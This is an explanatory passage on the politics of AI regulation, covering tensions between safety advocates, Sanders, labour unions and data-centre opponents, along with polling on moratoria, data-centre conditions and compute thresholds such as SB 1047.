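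Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* explains why closer cooperation is difficult. About 200 people came to a safety protest in San Francisco in March. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, chose a narrow demand, a pause that each company would join if the others did, because he wanted to reach the companies' staff. At a joint protest in London, one safety supporter felt he was lending his presence to a general campaign against large technology firms. In a North Carolina primary, a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed the opponent of Sanders's candidate. The labour journalist Brian Merchant says Sanders's talk of extinction alienates some people on the labour left.

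Environmental campaigners have moved a little towards the safety side. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams opinion article from a partner organisation of Food & Water Watch, calls for a ban on superintelligence alongside the construction pause. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have also called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

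The blogger Andy Masley, who is worried about advanced AI and has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centres, thinks safety advocates should keep their distance from campaigns against them. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by only five to ten hours. Frontier training happens on about a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He argues that other restrictions on building mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users. If he is right, local moratoria burden small users and leave the largest training runs alone, which is the reverse of what a hybrid package is meant to do. He also worries that voters will think a moratorium has dealt with AI and lose interest in rules for models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety needs a different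 kind of movement*, warns that people hate being told what to think, and gives the corrections about data centres as an example.

Labour is divided over restrictions. *Injury to One*, by Joe Wilkins, reports that leaders of some of the largest American unions met Sanders and supported his call for a pause. But TechRadar's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* reports that seven unions, including the electrical workers, have joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance, which lobbies against moratoria. Unions whose members build data centres and unions whose members fear replacement would want different things from a policy that combines restrictions with public compute.

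### What the polls can and cannot say

The alliance's survey is the closest thing to a test of whether concessions change minds. Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (2026) reports that in August 2026 only 19 per cent of people in Indiana supported building more data centres there, but 44 per cent did when the question included the alliance's conditions. Those conditions are that large users pay their own electricity costs and that companies make enforceable promises on water and community benefits. An interested party paid for the survey. The conditions also mostly reduce the harm that people complained about, so the result is better evidence about the effect of reducing harm than about the effect of offering other benefits in return.

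Polls show broad support for AI safety but give little evidence of support for compute thresholds. Alexander reports that the jointly worded survey on SB 1047 found most Californians in favour, but does not give the question, so it is unclear whether respondents heard about the 10^26 threshold or CalCompute. According to the Common Dreams article, a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 79 per cent of voters put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Someone could share that priority and still oppose a particular rule.

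None of these results shows what people think of a public cluster, or whether adding one makes a restriction more popular. A pollster could test the effect on popularity by describing a rule for training runs that cost more than $100 million to half the respondents, and the same rule with a funded cluster to the rest. Few voters would ever use the cluster, so they may not be the best people to ask. The same experiment on university researchers and open-source developers would come closer to testing the bargain SB 1047's sponsors had in mind.
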